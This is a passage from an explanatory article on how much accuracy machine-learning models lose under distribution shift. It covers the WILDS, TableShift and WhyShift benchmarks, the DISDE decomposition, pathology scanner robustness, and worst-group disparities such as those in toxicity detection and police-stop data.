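| ENCODE (MAX, liver) | 23.3 | 12.6 | Test-to-test |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 | Mixed-to-test |
| Amazon (clothing) | 0.2 | 7.8 | Test-to-test |

The choice of comparison roughly halves three of the drops and enlarges the other two. In RxRx1, where the model recognizes genetic treatments from images of cells, the comparison matters because the test set from familiar batches contains slightly more of a rare cell type on which the model does badly. This lowers the ID score and makes the drop look too small.

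The wheat results also vary by location. The detector trained in Europe scored 77.1% on new European photos. On one set of photos from Kansas it scored 48.9%, while the detector with mixed training scored 73.3%, so most of the loss came from the shift. On one set from Arizona, the Europe-trained detector scored 16.0% and the one with mixed training scored 34.7%. Most of that loss remained after mixed training, and Koh and colleagues point to the photos' strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves. In Saskatoon, Canada, the two detectors scored almost the same, 77.1% and 78.3%.

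Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the tumour classifier's training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. This 11.9-point gain is probably too low an estimate of the drop caused by the shift, because accuracy was still about 10 points below the 93.2% at the training hospitals. The remaining gap could mean that the test patches are harder, or that one slide is too little to learn from. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same underlying slides in which altering the colours of the training images closed the gap, which favours the second explanation. The results also varied a lot between training runs, and the standard error of the 11.9-point difference is about 3.7 points.

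### A disparity that shift did not cause

Retraining can also show that shift is not responsible for a model's poor performance on a group, as it did for a police-stops dataset that WILDS rejected. The data come from New York City's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy as racially discriminatory and chose the data as a realistic example of records shaped by biased policing.

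The data cover more than 500,000 stops between 2009 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of them. Koh and colleagues trained a simple model (logistic regression) to predict whether an officer would find one, using 29 details that the officer could observe beforehand, such as whether a radio call had prompted the stop. In the comparison by race, the model also received the police precinct. They trained on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested on stops from 2011 and 2012. They set a single threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the people who had weapons, and calculated precision, the share of flagged people who had one.

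| Training data | Precision, Black pedestrians | Precision, Hispanic pedestrians | Precision, white pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians of all groups | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
| Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

The two training sets were equal in size. Training only on Black pedestrians hardly changed the model's precision on them, though it should have helped if the model had done badly because it learned mostly from other people. Precision was 7.5% in the Bronx and 22.4% in Manhattan, and training only on Bronx stops also made little difference, giving 7.4% in the Bronx. A lack of data can't explain the racial disparity either, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops.

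Koh and colleagues conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and that better predictions might require more information about each stop. The labels need not be wrong, since an officer may correctly record whether a pedestrian had a weapon even if the other details on the form are little use for predicting this.

The metric may also contribute to the gap. Koh and colleagues cite a finding that, among people stopped by police, Black people were five times less likely than white people to have a weapon. Suppose a model flags 60% of armed people and 10% of unarmed people in each of two groups. Its precision is 40% in a group where 10% of people are armed, but 11% in a group where 2% are. Precision can therefore differ greatly between groups even when the model distinguishes armed from unarmed people equally well in both.

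### Changed inputs or a changed relation

Retraining can show how much accuracy is lost to a shift, but not how much of that loss comes from covariate shift (a change in the input distribution, $P(X)$) and how much from concept shift (a change in how the label depends on the inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method for dividing a drop between the two.

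Suppose a model trained in one state to predict whether people have a job is now used in another. Its only input is age group. The figures are again invented.

| Age group | Share of people, training state | Share of people, new state | Model's error, training state | Model's error, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

The overall error is 14% in the training state and 31% in the new one, a rise of 17 points. To divide it up, Cai and colleagues construct an artificial population $S$ that favours inputs common in both places. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the shares of input $x$ in the training and new data, its share in $S$ is proportional to

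$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Here, $S$ is half under 40 and half 40 and over. Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the model's error on input $x$ in the training state and the new state. The rise in error then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{20-14\,=\,6}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]}_{25-20\,=\,5}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{31-25\,=\,6}.$$

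The middle part, 5 points, is the difference in accuracy between the two states on the same mix of people, so it can only come from a difference in how employment relates to age. The other 12 points come from the change in the mix. Cai and colleagues divide these between hard cases that were fairly common in training and cases that were rare or absent, though they admit the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

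The division can help developers choose a remedy. If the model predicts poorly for people who were in the training data but are more common in the new state, giving those people more weight in training may be enough. If it predicts poorly for people who were almost absent from the training data, developers need data on them. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, they may need new labels from the new state, or an additional input that explains the change.

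Real data have too many combinations of inputs for a table like this one, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the training data or the new data. With equal amounts of each, they weight every training example by the estimated probability that it came from the new data, and every new example by the estimated probability that it came from the training data. The weighted examples represent $S$. An input that could only have come from one of the two datasets gets a weight near zero.

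They tested DISDE on US census data from 2018, with shifts whose causes they knew:

| Shift | Hard cases common in training | Changed relation | Cases rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the inputs | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People aged 25 or under to the whole population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under to the whole population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

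The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy, with standard errors of about one point or less. In every row, the largest part matches the cause that Cai and colleagues built in. Remedies aimed at those causes also raised accuracy. Adding education to the inputs raised it in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, collecting data on all ages raised it from 66% to 73%. Where older people were scarce in the training data but not absent, reweighting that data raised it from 69% to 80%. But Cai and colleagues already knew which input was missing in the Maryland case. An analyst who didn't know would learn from DISDE that the relation had changed, but would still have to guess why.

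DISDE can also help explain why a remedy failed. A training method called DANN trains a network to represent old and new images so that they are hard to tell apart. Cai and colleagues applied it to the FMoW satellite images and analysed the network's internal features rather than the raw pixels. With standard training, the model lost 7.4 points of average accuracy, nearly all of it from changed features. With DANN, changed features accounted for a loss of only 1.7 points, but a changed relation between features and labels accounted for 5.3, so the total loss was about the same.

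Unlike retraining, DISDE doesn't separate shift from difficulty. If people over 40 in the invented example are hard for any model to predict, most of the 12 points from the changed mix would remain after retraining in the new state. The part due to a changed relation can also be large just because employment is less predictable in the new state. Using both methods is therefore worthwhile, because DISDE locates the extra errors and retraining shows how many of them are avoidable.

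The method also requires some overlap between the old and new inputs. It works only for a loss averaged over examples, which rules out macro F1 and worst-group accuracy, the metrics for several WILDS datasets.

### Which kind of shift is more common?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census records). Their testbed, WhyShift, uses five datasets on income, moving house, public health insurance, taxi journeys and road accidents. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations and examined 169 pairs of source and target data, mostly from different places.

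Liu and colleagues first checked some popular tabular benchmarks using a measure called relative regret, essentially a test-to-test comparison expressed as a ratio. It divides the error of a model trained on the source by the error of the best model trained on the target, then subtracts one. In the wheat example, with the mixed-training detector standing in for the best model, errors of 40% and 32% give a regret of 25%. Regret was small for shifts between demographic groups in those benchmarks, such as from white men to non-white women. A model trained on one group did nearly as well on the other group as a model trained for that group. They therefore looked for larger changes between places and years.

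| Task | Source and target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
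| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling ages, because changed inputs dominated few of the natural shifts. In 87.2% of the pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for over half the drop. The paper's introduction gives 80% for what appears to be the same count.

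The likely reason is missing information. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels usually contain what determines the label. A census record with nine columns leaves out much of what affects a person's income, and the missing factors differ from place to place. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in a much larger set of 7,650 tabular shifts. Changes in the relation between inputs and labels were more prevalent in those data, whereas changes in the inputs are more dominant in images.

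Liu and colleagues examined the shift from California to Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place, weighted both towards the kinds of people found in both places, and used a small decision tree to find where the predictions differed most. The largest differences were for university graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Those jobs depend on communication, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey to the inputs. The accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same addition made no significant difference for a shift from California to South Dakota.

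The result also shows that the size of the "changed relation" depends partly on which inputs the dataset records. Most of it disappeared when Liu and colleagues added a column, although the incomes in Puerto Rico were the same. The WhyShift percentages therefore apply to these particular sets of inputs, and might be lower if the records included more information.

The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and changed relations are still the most prevalent kind of shift.

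*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces SHIFT, a newer framework for finding subgroups with large accuracy losses. It starts with a simpler split of the average drop into two parts. For the invented employment figures, it would attribute 12 points to changed inputs and 5 to the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It then checks whether either change has caused a large loss in some subgroup, since an average loss of 2 points could be a loss of 20 points for a tenth of the population and none for the rest. For more detailed explanations, SHIFT examines changes that involve only a few input variables.

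## How much accuracy do models lose on new domains?

Six of the ten WILDS datasets mainly test whether a model still works on new cameras, hospitals, laboratory batches, molecules, continents or code repositories. Koh and colleagues trained standard models on all six and found a substantial drop in performance on each. In the other four datasets (CivilComments, Amazon, FMoW and PovertyMap), the score depends on the groups where a model performs worst.

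| Dataset | Metric | ID | OOD | Drop | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | Background, lighting, camera angle, local animals |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | Staining, scanner, patients |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | Laboratory conditions |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | Molecular structure |
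| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | Wheat variety, planting density, growth stage, camera |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | Code libraries and the names they use |

These results are from 2020 and 2021, with networks that were standard at the time. For RxRx1 and GlobalWheat, the ID and OOD scores are for the same test domains, so harder test data can't explain the drop. It could explain part of the drop on the other four datasets.

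### What misleads the models

A camera trap doesn't move, so all its photos share a background, and the same few species tend to appear in them. A model can get many training photos right by associating each background with the animal that usually appears there. At a new camera, that association is useless or harmful. Koh and colleagues suggest this as a likely cause of the iWildCam drop.

In the tumour data, slide colours vary between hospitals because of differences in staining. A model trained on slides from only three hospitals may learn to associate a certain shade of purple with tumour, even though the same shade appears in ordinary tissue at a hospital that stains more heavily.

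RxRx1 comes from Recursion, a company that runs automated biology experiments. Recursion treated human cells with short pieces of RNA, most of them designed to suppress a single gene each, and the model has to identify the treatment from a microscope image. Recursion repeated the experiment 51 times. Temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations vary slightly between batches even when staff control them carefully, and this changes how the cells look. These changes are hard to correct for because some of them work through the same biology as the treatments. For example, a richer growth medium can make cells multiply, and so can a change in the activity of growth genes, so a model that ignored every sign of extra growth would lose some of the evidence it needs to identify the treatment.

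For each molecule, the model predicts the results of 128 laboratory tests, such as whether it binds to a certain enzyme. The training molecules come in families that share a core structure, with about eight molecules per family on average, and the test molecules have cores that the model has never seen. The share of positive results is about the same in both sets, so Koh and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the change in structure. What the model learns about which attachments make one core active may not help much with a different core.

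The wheat detector was trained on photos from 18 sessions in Europe, 13 of them in France. Elsewhere the varieties differ, and denser planting makes the heads overlap. Accuracy fell from 77.1% on new European photos to 68.6% in Asia and Africa and 51.2% in North America and Australia. The loss can also vary from one day to the next. Researchers in Ciudad Obregón, Mexico, photographed wheat on three days in one week of March 2020, at the same growth stage and with the same type of equipment. Adding photos from the test domains to the training data raised accuracy by 17.9 points for the first day, 2.3 for the second and 15.1 for the third. With only 30 to 39 test photos per day, some of that variation is probably chance, but the shift clearly involves more than a change of continent.

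The function names in a program depend partly on which libraries the project uses. A code-completion model can learn the functions of NumPy, a popular numerical library, from thousands of repositories, but it has no such examples for names defined within a new project. Popular libraries appear in both the training and the test repositories, so much of what the model learned still applies.

### Why these drops can't be ranked or averaged

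How the two losses compare depends on the measure, and there is no neutral way to choose one. The tumour classifier lost 22.9 percentage points under the hospital shift, more than twice the cell classifier's 9.9, but each model lost about a quarter of its correct answers. The tumour classifier's error rate rose more than fourfold, from 6.8% to 29.7%, while the cell classifier's rose by only a sixth, from 60.2% to 70.1%. Guessing would score 50% on the tumour task and less than 0.1% on the cell task, which has 1,139 possible answers.

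Other metrics differ even more from the share of correct answers. Detection accuracy for wheat is the number of wheat heads found, divided by the sum of heads found, heads missed and false alarms. A detector that finds 80 of 100 heads and raises 20 false alarms scores $80/(80+20+20)$, or 67%. In the molecule data, only 1.4% of the test results are positive, so ranking molecules at random would give an average precision of about 1.4%, and a score of 27.2% is far better than chance.

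The size of the drop can depend on the metric, even for a single model. On iWildCam, macro F1 fell by 16.0 points, while ordinary accuracy, which mostly reflects empty frames and common animals, fell by only 4.1, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The average of the six drops is 12.9, but this number is hard to interpret because it combines different metrics.

Accuracy also depends on which new domains are tested. The cell classifier scored 29.9% on the test batches and 19.4% on the validation batches, both new to it. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the validation batches containing more of the rare cell type that the model handles badly.

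### The same datasets since 2021

The WILDS leaderboard is no longer maintained, so there is no agreed record for any of these datasets. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), a paper on a new training method, gives recent scores for two of them, using a pretrained ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network. On Camelyon17, average accuracy was 88.7% with standard training and 96.7% with the new method. Both are far above the original 70.3%, and the second is also above the original ID score. The paper also lists a worst accuracy of 90.9% for its method, but the official test set has only one hospital, so its scoring may differ from that of Koh and colleagues. If the scores are comparable, most of the drop is gone, and more than two-thirds of the improvement came without any special training method.

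iWildCam has been much more stubborn with this kind of network. Standard training scored 31.3 and the new method 32.7, when one of the methods in the original WILDS experiments had already reached 32.8. Against the original ID score of 47.0, about 14 of the 16 points remain. (Larger pretrained models may do better.) A possible reason for the contrast is that a new stain changes every patch from a hospital in a similar way, while each new camera brings its own background and its own mix of species.

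Some newer iWildCam scores are much lower than the 2020 baseline. For example, the best macro F1 in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) is 14.74. Papers often use smaller images or shorter training to save computation, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that models have got worse. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) warns that its own lighter set-up doesn't reproduce leaderboard results. Such scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within a paper.

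The RxRx1 drop came partly from the benchmark's restrictions. Koh and colleagues took their test batches from a 2019 competition, whose best entrants were almost perfectly accurate on them. Those entrants had larger images, with six colour channels instead of the three in WILDS, and combined two photos of each sample. They also used the labels of some control samples in the test batches and exploited the plate layout, in which the same 277 treatments always share a plate. WILDS withholds the control labels to match the usual domain-generalization setting. Koh and colleagues also advise against exploiting the plate layout, because it doesn't help a model recognize treatments in a new batch. But a laboratory that only wanted the right answers could use all of this. The baselines for molecules, wheat and code also come from older models, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current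 model would lose.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes DeepFaune-SSA, a camera-trap system that doesn't follow the WILDS rules. It finds animals with MegaDetector, which WILDS left out, and then classifies them. On images from datasets it had not trained on, it reached a macro F1 of 90.2, on the same 100-point scale used for iWildCam. Its accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the background of any one habitat. Its score can't be compared with the 31.0 on iWildCam because the species and photos are different.

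The size of the system's own drop is also uncertain. On familiar data, the classifier alone scored 99.1 on pictures cropped to the animal, 8.9 points higher than the system's score on new data. The full system, including the detector, had an F1 of 91.6 on familiar data, 1.4 points higher than on new data. But that F1 is probably too low, because detected animals that the annotators had missed were counted as false alarms. The true drop may lie between 1.4 and 8.9 points.

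### Drops on tabular data

WILDS has no tabular data, the kind that banks, hospitals and governments mostly use for predictions. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) addresses this gap with 15 tasks with yes-or-no answers from health, finance, education and public policy. Each dataset had to be public and real, have at least 1,000 rows, and show a statistically significant change in accuracy. This last requirement gives TableShift the same selection bias as WILDS.

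Gardner and colleagues measured the drops with XGBoost or LightGBM, two methods that combine many small decision trees and remain among the best for tables. These are ten of the 15 tasks:

| Prediction | Domains differ in | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of credit risk | 22.6 |
| Person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
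| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Person voted in a US presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Household received food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Worker earns $56,000 or more | Region | 1.3 |

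All 15 tasks are scored by accuracy, so they are easier to compare than the WILDS datasets. The median drop is 5.1 points, which is fairly modest given that the tasks were chosen because models lose accuracy on them. The three shifts between regions all cause small drops, and the one for voting is only 1.6 times its standard error. Liu and colleagues found a 10.3-point drop in income prediction from California to Puerto Rico, which shows that geography can matter much more when the two places are very different.

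A change in the share of positive labels strongly predicted the drop in accuracy. Suppose 80% of borrowers in one group repay their loans and 60% in another. A model that always predicts repayment loses 20 percentage points of accuracy when it moves from the first group to the second. Real models do better than that, but many also lean towards the more common answer.

Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods and found that in-distribution (ID) accuracy and the change in the share of positive labels together explained 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Much of that variance comes from some tasks being harder than others, and ID accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.81 with OOD accuracy. The finding is still useful because a hospital, for example, may know what share of its patients return within 30 days long before it can test a model on them. A share very different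 from the one in the training data is a warning that the model may be less accurate there.

This doesn't mean that label shift in the strict sense caused the drops. The overall share of positive labels depends on both the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels:

$$P(y)=\sum_x P(y\mid x)\,P(x).$$

If people with the same recorded characteristics become less likely to repay, the share of repaid loans falls. The result is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that shifts in tabular data are mainly changes in how characteristics relate to outcomes. Such changes may also help explain why the label-shift methods Gardner and colleagues tested did not remove the link between label change and lost accuracy.

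### Comparing with a model trained on the new domain

A raw drop in accuracy reflects both the shift and the difficulty of the new domain. The most informative recent figures therefore come from a benchmark in which a second model is trained on the new domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for tasks with several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The table gives the results for a standard model trained on the other domains and for one trained on the new domain.

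| Task | Test domain | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the test domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a kitchen, from video and sound | Kitchen 1 | 57.5% | 60.2% | 2.8 |
| | Kitchen 3 | 60.7% | 76.8% | 16.1 |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon characters, from video and sound | People | 75.9% | 92.8% | 16.8 |
| | Cartoons | 53.4% | 88.5% | 35.1 |
| Faults in a motor, from vibration and sound | Operating condition 2 | 83.9% | 99.8% | 15.9 |
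| | Operating condition 1 | 42.3% | 99.8% | 57.6 |

Kitchen 1 has the lowest score of the three kitchens in the dataset but also the smallest gap, because even a model trained in that kitchen gets only 60.2% right. (The gap is larger, up to 8.7 points, with other combinations of inputs.) For the motor under operating condition 1, by contrast, a model trained on the right data makes almost no mistakes, so practically all of the 57.6 points are avoidable.

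The action-recognition models used networks pretrained on large video and audio collections, but they still lost 15 points or more in most of these tests. The cartoon result is weak evidence about ordinary use, since few people would train a system on humans and animals and then use it on cartoons. The fault-detection test is more realistic because factory motors routinely run under new conditions, but its network was small, with only four layers for each kind of signal.

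### Hospitals and scanners

Since WILDS, researchers have examined these losses most closely in pathology. The drop between hospitals can now be modest. For example, Vardi and colleagues tested a lung-cancer classifier that lost about 4 points. But a model with a small average drop can still depend strongly on the hospital.

In June 2026, researchers from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and the company Aignostics published PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 tissue patches from 34 medical centres, and applied it to 20 pathology foundation models. They could identify which hospital a patch came from using a model's internal features, with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

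PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, is high if images that lie close together in a model's internal representation tend to share a tissue or cancer type, and low if they tend to share a medical centre (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported that further training raised the index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores converging on about 0.9.

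The index measures a risk and can't be converted into points of lost accuracy. A classifier built on these features could ignore the hospital, but it is more likely to rely on it when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the training data, for example because one centre supplied most of the cancers.

A more direct test is to compare a model's predictions on different slides from the same patient. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) used two slides from each of 2,875 people with bowel cancer. A laboratory in the UK stained and scanned one slide, and a laboratory in Norway stained the other and scanned it on five different machines. The team trained models to predict patient outcomes using features from eight foundation models. Predictions for the same patient agreed across slides and scanners about 75% of the time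 with the least consistent foundation model, 82% with the next, and 85% to 91% with the other six.

Each patient's tumour was the same in every scan, so all of this disagreement is technical. With only two possible answers, one of two conflicting predictions must be wrong, so 25% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 12.5% across the two scanners. Accuracy could still be the same on both scanners if the predictions from each were wrong equally often but for different patients. A hospital that replaced its scanner might then see no change in overall accuracy even though a quarter of its patients received a different prognosis.

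Henriksen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by penalizing models during training for giving different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. Agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models. In a second task, predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement for the foundation model Virchow2 rose from 80% to 97%. Its predictions also improved, with AUC (the probability that it ranked a patient whose cancer had spread above one whose cancer had not) rising from 0.63 to 0.73.

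Some pathology shifts reduce accuracy less. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, varied the stain and the scanner and found that several foundation models stayed fairly accurate, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Similarly, in the WILDS tumour data, adding a single slide from the test hospital to the training set raised accuracy there by about 12 points.

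## How much accuracy do models lose on particular subpopulations?

A model can have high average accuracy and fail badly on one group, because a small group hardly affects the average. The CivilComments test set contains 133,782 online comments, and only 520 of them are toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. A model that got all 520 wrong would lose 0.4 percentage points of average accuracy.

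These are Koh and colleagues' results for standard models, from 2020 and 2021, on the four WILDS datasets that score a model on the groups where it does worst:

| Dataset | Score | Comparison | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
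| PovertyMap | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The baseline for CivilComments and Amazon is the same model's average accuracy. Unlike the mixed-to-test score used for FMoW and PovertyMap, this baseline doesn't control for difficulty.

### How an identity becomes a false cue

At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment in CivilComments, marking whether it was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups. A comment can belong to several groups, or to none if it mentions no identity.

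Grouping comments only by the eight identities would not be enough, because a model could have the same accuracy on two identities while flagging many harmless comments about one and missing many toxic comments about the other.

The standard model did worse on toxic comments, which are a minority of the data. It caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions, for example. Much of this is a simple problem of class imbalance. When Koh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. The gap shrank from 36.2 points to 20.6, although this training made no use of the identities. (Group DRO, a method that puts extra weight on the worst-served group, reached 70.0%.)

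The effect of the identities is easier to see in a model that balances the two kinds of comment:

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
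| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The model flags harmless comments more often when they mention an identity that attracts a larger share of toxic comments. Suppose a certain phrase is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whatever identity they mention. With the proportions in the table, a comment with this phrase has a 24% chance of being toxic if it mentions Christians and a 58% chance if it mentions Black people. A model that minimizes average loss will pass the first and flag the second. Standard training encourages this because it raises accuracy on data like the training data. But it also makes harmless comments about Black people almost four times as likely to be flagged as harmless comments about Christians, and the association between identity and toxicity may not hold on another website.

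A false cue mostly raises one error rate and lowers the other. But the two rates add up to 48 points for comments that mention Black people and 38 for those that mention Christians, which suggests that the former are also harder to classify. Koh and colleagues say annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention some identities. They couldn't check this by training a model only on comments that mention a single identity, because those that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

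In practice, human moderators might handle the comments that a model is unsure about. Koh and colleagues cite a finding that letting models abstain in this way can worsen disparities between subpopulations.

### Reviewers whose ratings are hard to predict

In the Amazon dataset, the model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave from the text of the review. Its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, but some of this variation is due to chance because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. As with the Yelp reviews, Koh and colleagues calculated the 10th percentile of reviewer accuracy that chance alone would produce, which is 65.4% here. Chance accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap between average accuracy and the actual 10th percentile, and real differences between reviewers account for the other 11.6.

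The fact that all the test reviewers were new to the model explains little of the gap. Even for reviewers in the training data, average accuracy was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points. Balancing the star ratings in training didn't help. Koh and colleagues suggest that some people write reviews that reveal little about their rating. If someone writes "works fine" for both three stars and five, more reviews by other people won't help the model tell which rating they gave.

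### When time and region shift together

For the FMoW satellite images, Koh and colleagues also report the standard model's accuracy in each region:

| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 onwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |

Africa had the second-highest accuracy of the five regions on images from the training years, and the disparity appeared only on images from other years. Accuracy in the other four regions fell by an average of 5.7 points, and the same drop would have left Africa at about 63%. The combined effect of the shifts in time and region is far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

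Replacing some training images with the same number of later ones raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. On later images, the gap between average accuracy and accuracy in the worst region fell from 20.7 points to 8.8. So most of the disparity comes from the shift, though the later images also seem somewhat harder.

Oceania also has few training images, yet accuracy remained highest there, so a shortage of images can't fully explain the low accuracy in Africa. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and roads in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinct and may have changed faster. Africa also has a very different mix of land uses, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes.

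PovertyMap tests models in new countries and divides places into urban and rural. The models estimate the wealth of African villages and urban neighbourhoods from satellite images, and are scored by the correlation between their estimates and survey results. Over all places, the correlation was 0.78 in new countries, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on data from every country. Because towns are much richer than villages, the overall correlation overstates how well a model ranks places within either group. Suppose half the places are urban, with average wealth 0.7 above the mean, and half are rural, with average wealth 0.7 below it, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.7. A model that could only tell town from countryside would have an overall correlation of 0.71 but could not rank places within either half.

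Within rural areas, the correlation was 0.46 in new countries and 0.60 when the training data included every country, compared with 0.59 and 0.65 in urban areas. One possible reason for the weaker rural results is that the model uses night-time lights, which are faint or absent across much of the countryside. The signs of wealth can also differ between countries. For example, a metal roof indicates a richer household in Kenya and Uganda, but not necessarily elsewhere.

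The rural data are also noisier. To protect privacy, the survey organizers move each recorded location by up to 2 km in towns and up to 10 km in the countryside. The images are about 6.7 km across, so some villages may lie outside their image. This could lower the rural score everywhere, but it doesn't explain the drop in new countries, where both models are tested with the same noise.

### Four causes of a low score

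These datasets illustrate four reasons why a model might do badly on a group, and each calls for a different remedy.

- The training data may contain too few examples of the group. More examples should then help, though in the police-stops data, training only on Black pedestrians made almost no difference.
- The model may rely on a spurious correlation, as with identity mentions. More data with the same association won't remove it, but counterexamples can, such as harmless comments about Black people.
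- The labels may be noisier. If 10% of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%, and the remedy is better labelling.
- The cases may be harder, because the input doesn't contain enough information. The model then needs a different input, such as a reviewer's earlier ratings.

Most research has focused on changing the training algorithm. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) instead studies how each group's share of the training data affects performance, an approach that mainly addresses the first two causes.

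### Small groups exaggerate the worst score

A worst-group score is biased downwards, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that random error has lowered. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 16 groups, and the test set has 100 examples of each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so the lowest of the 16 will average about 73%. The worst group would appear to be about 7 points below the average, even though the model is equally accurate on every group. With 1,000 examples per group, the lowest score would average about 78%.

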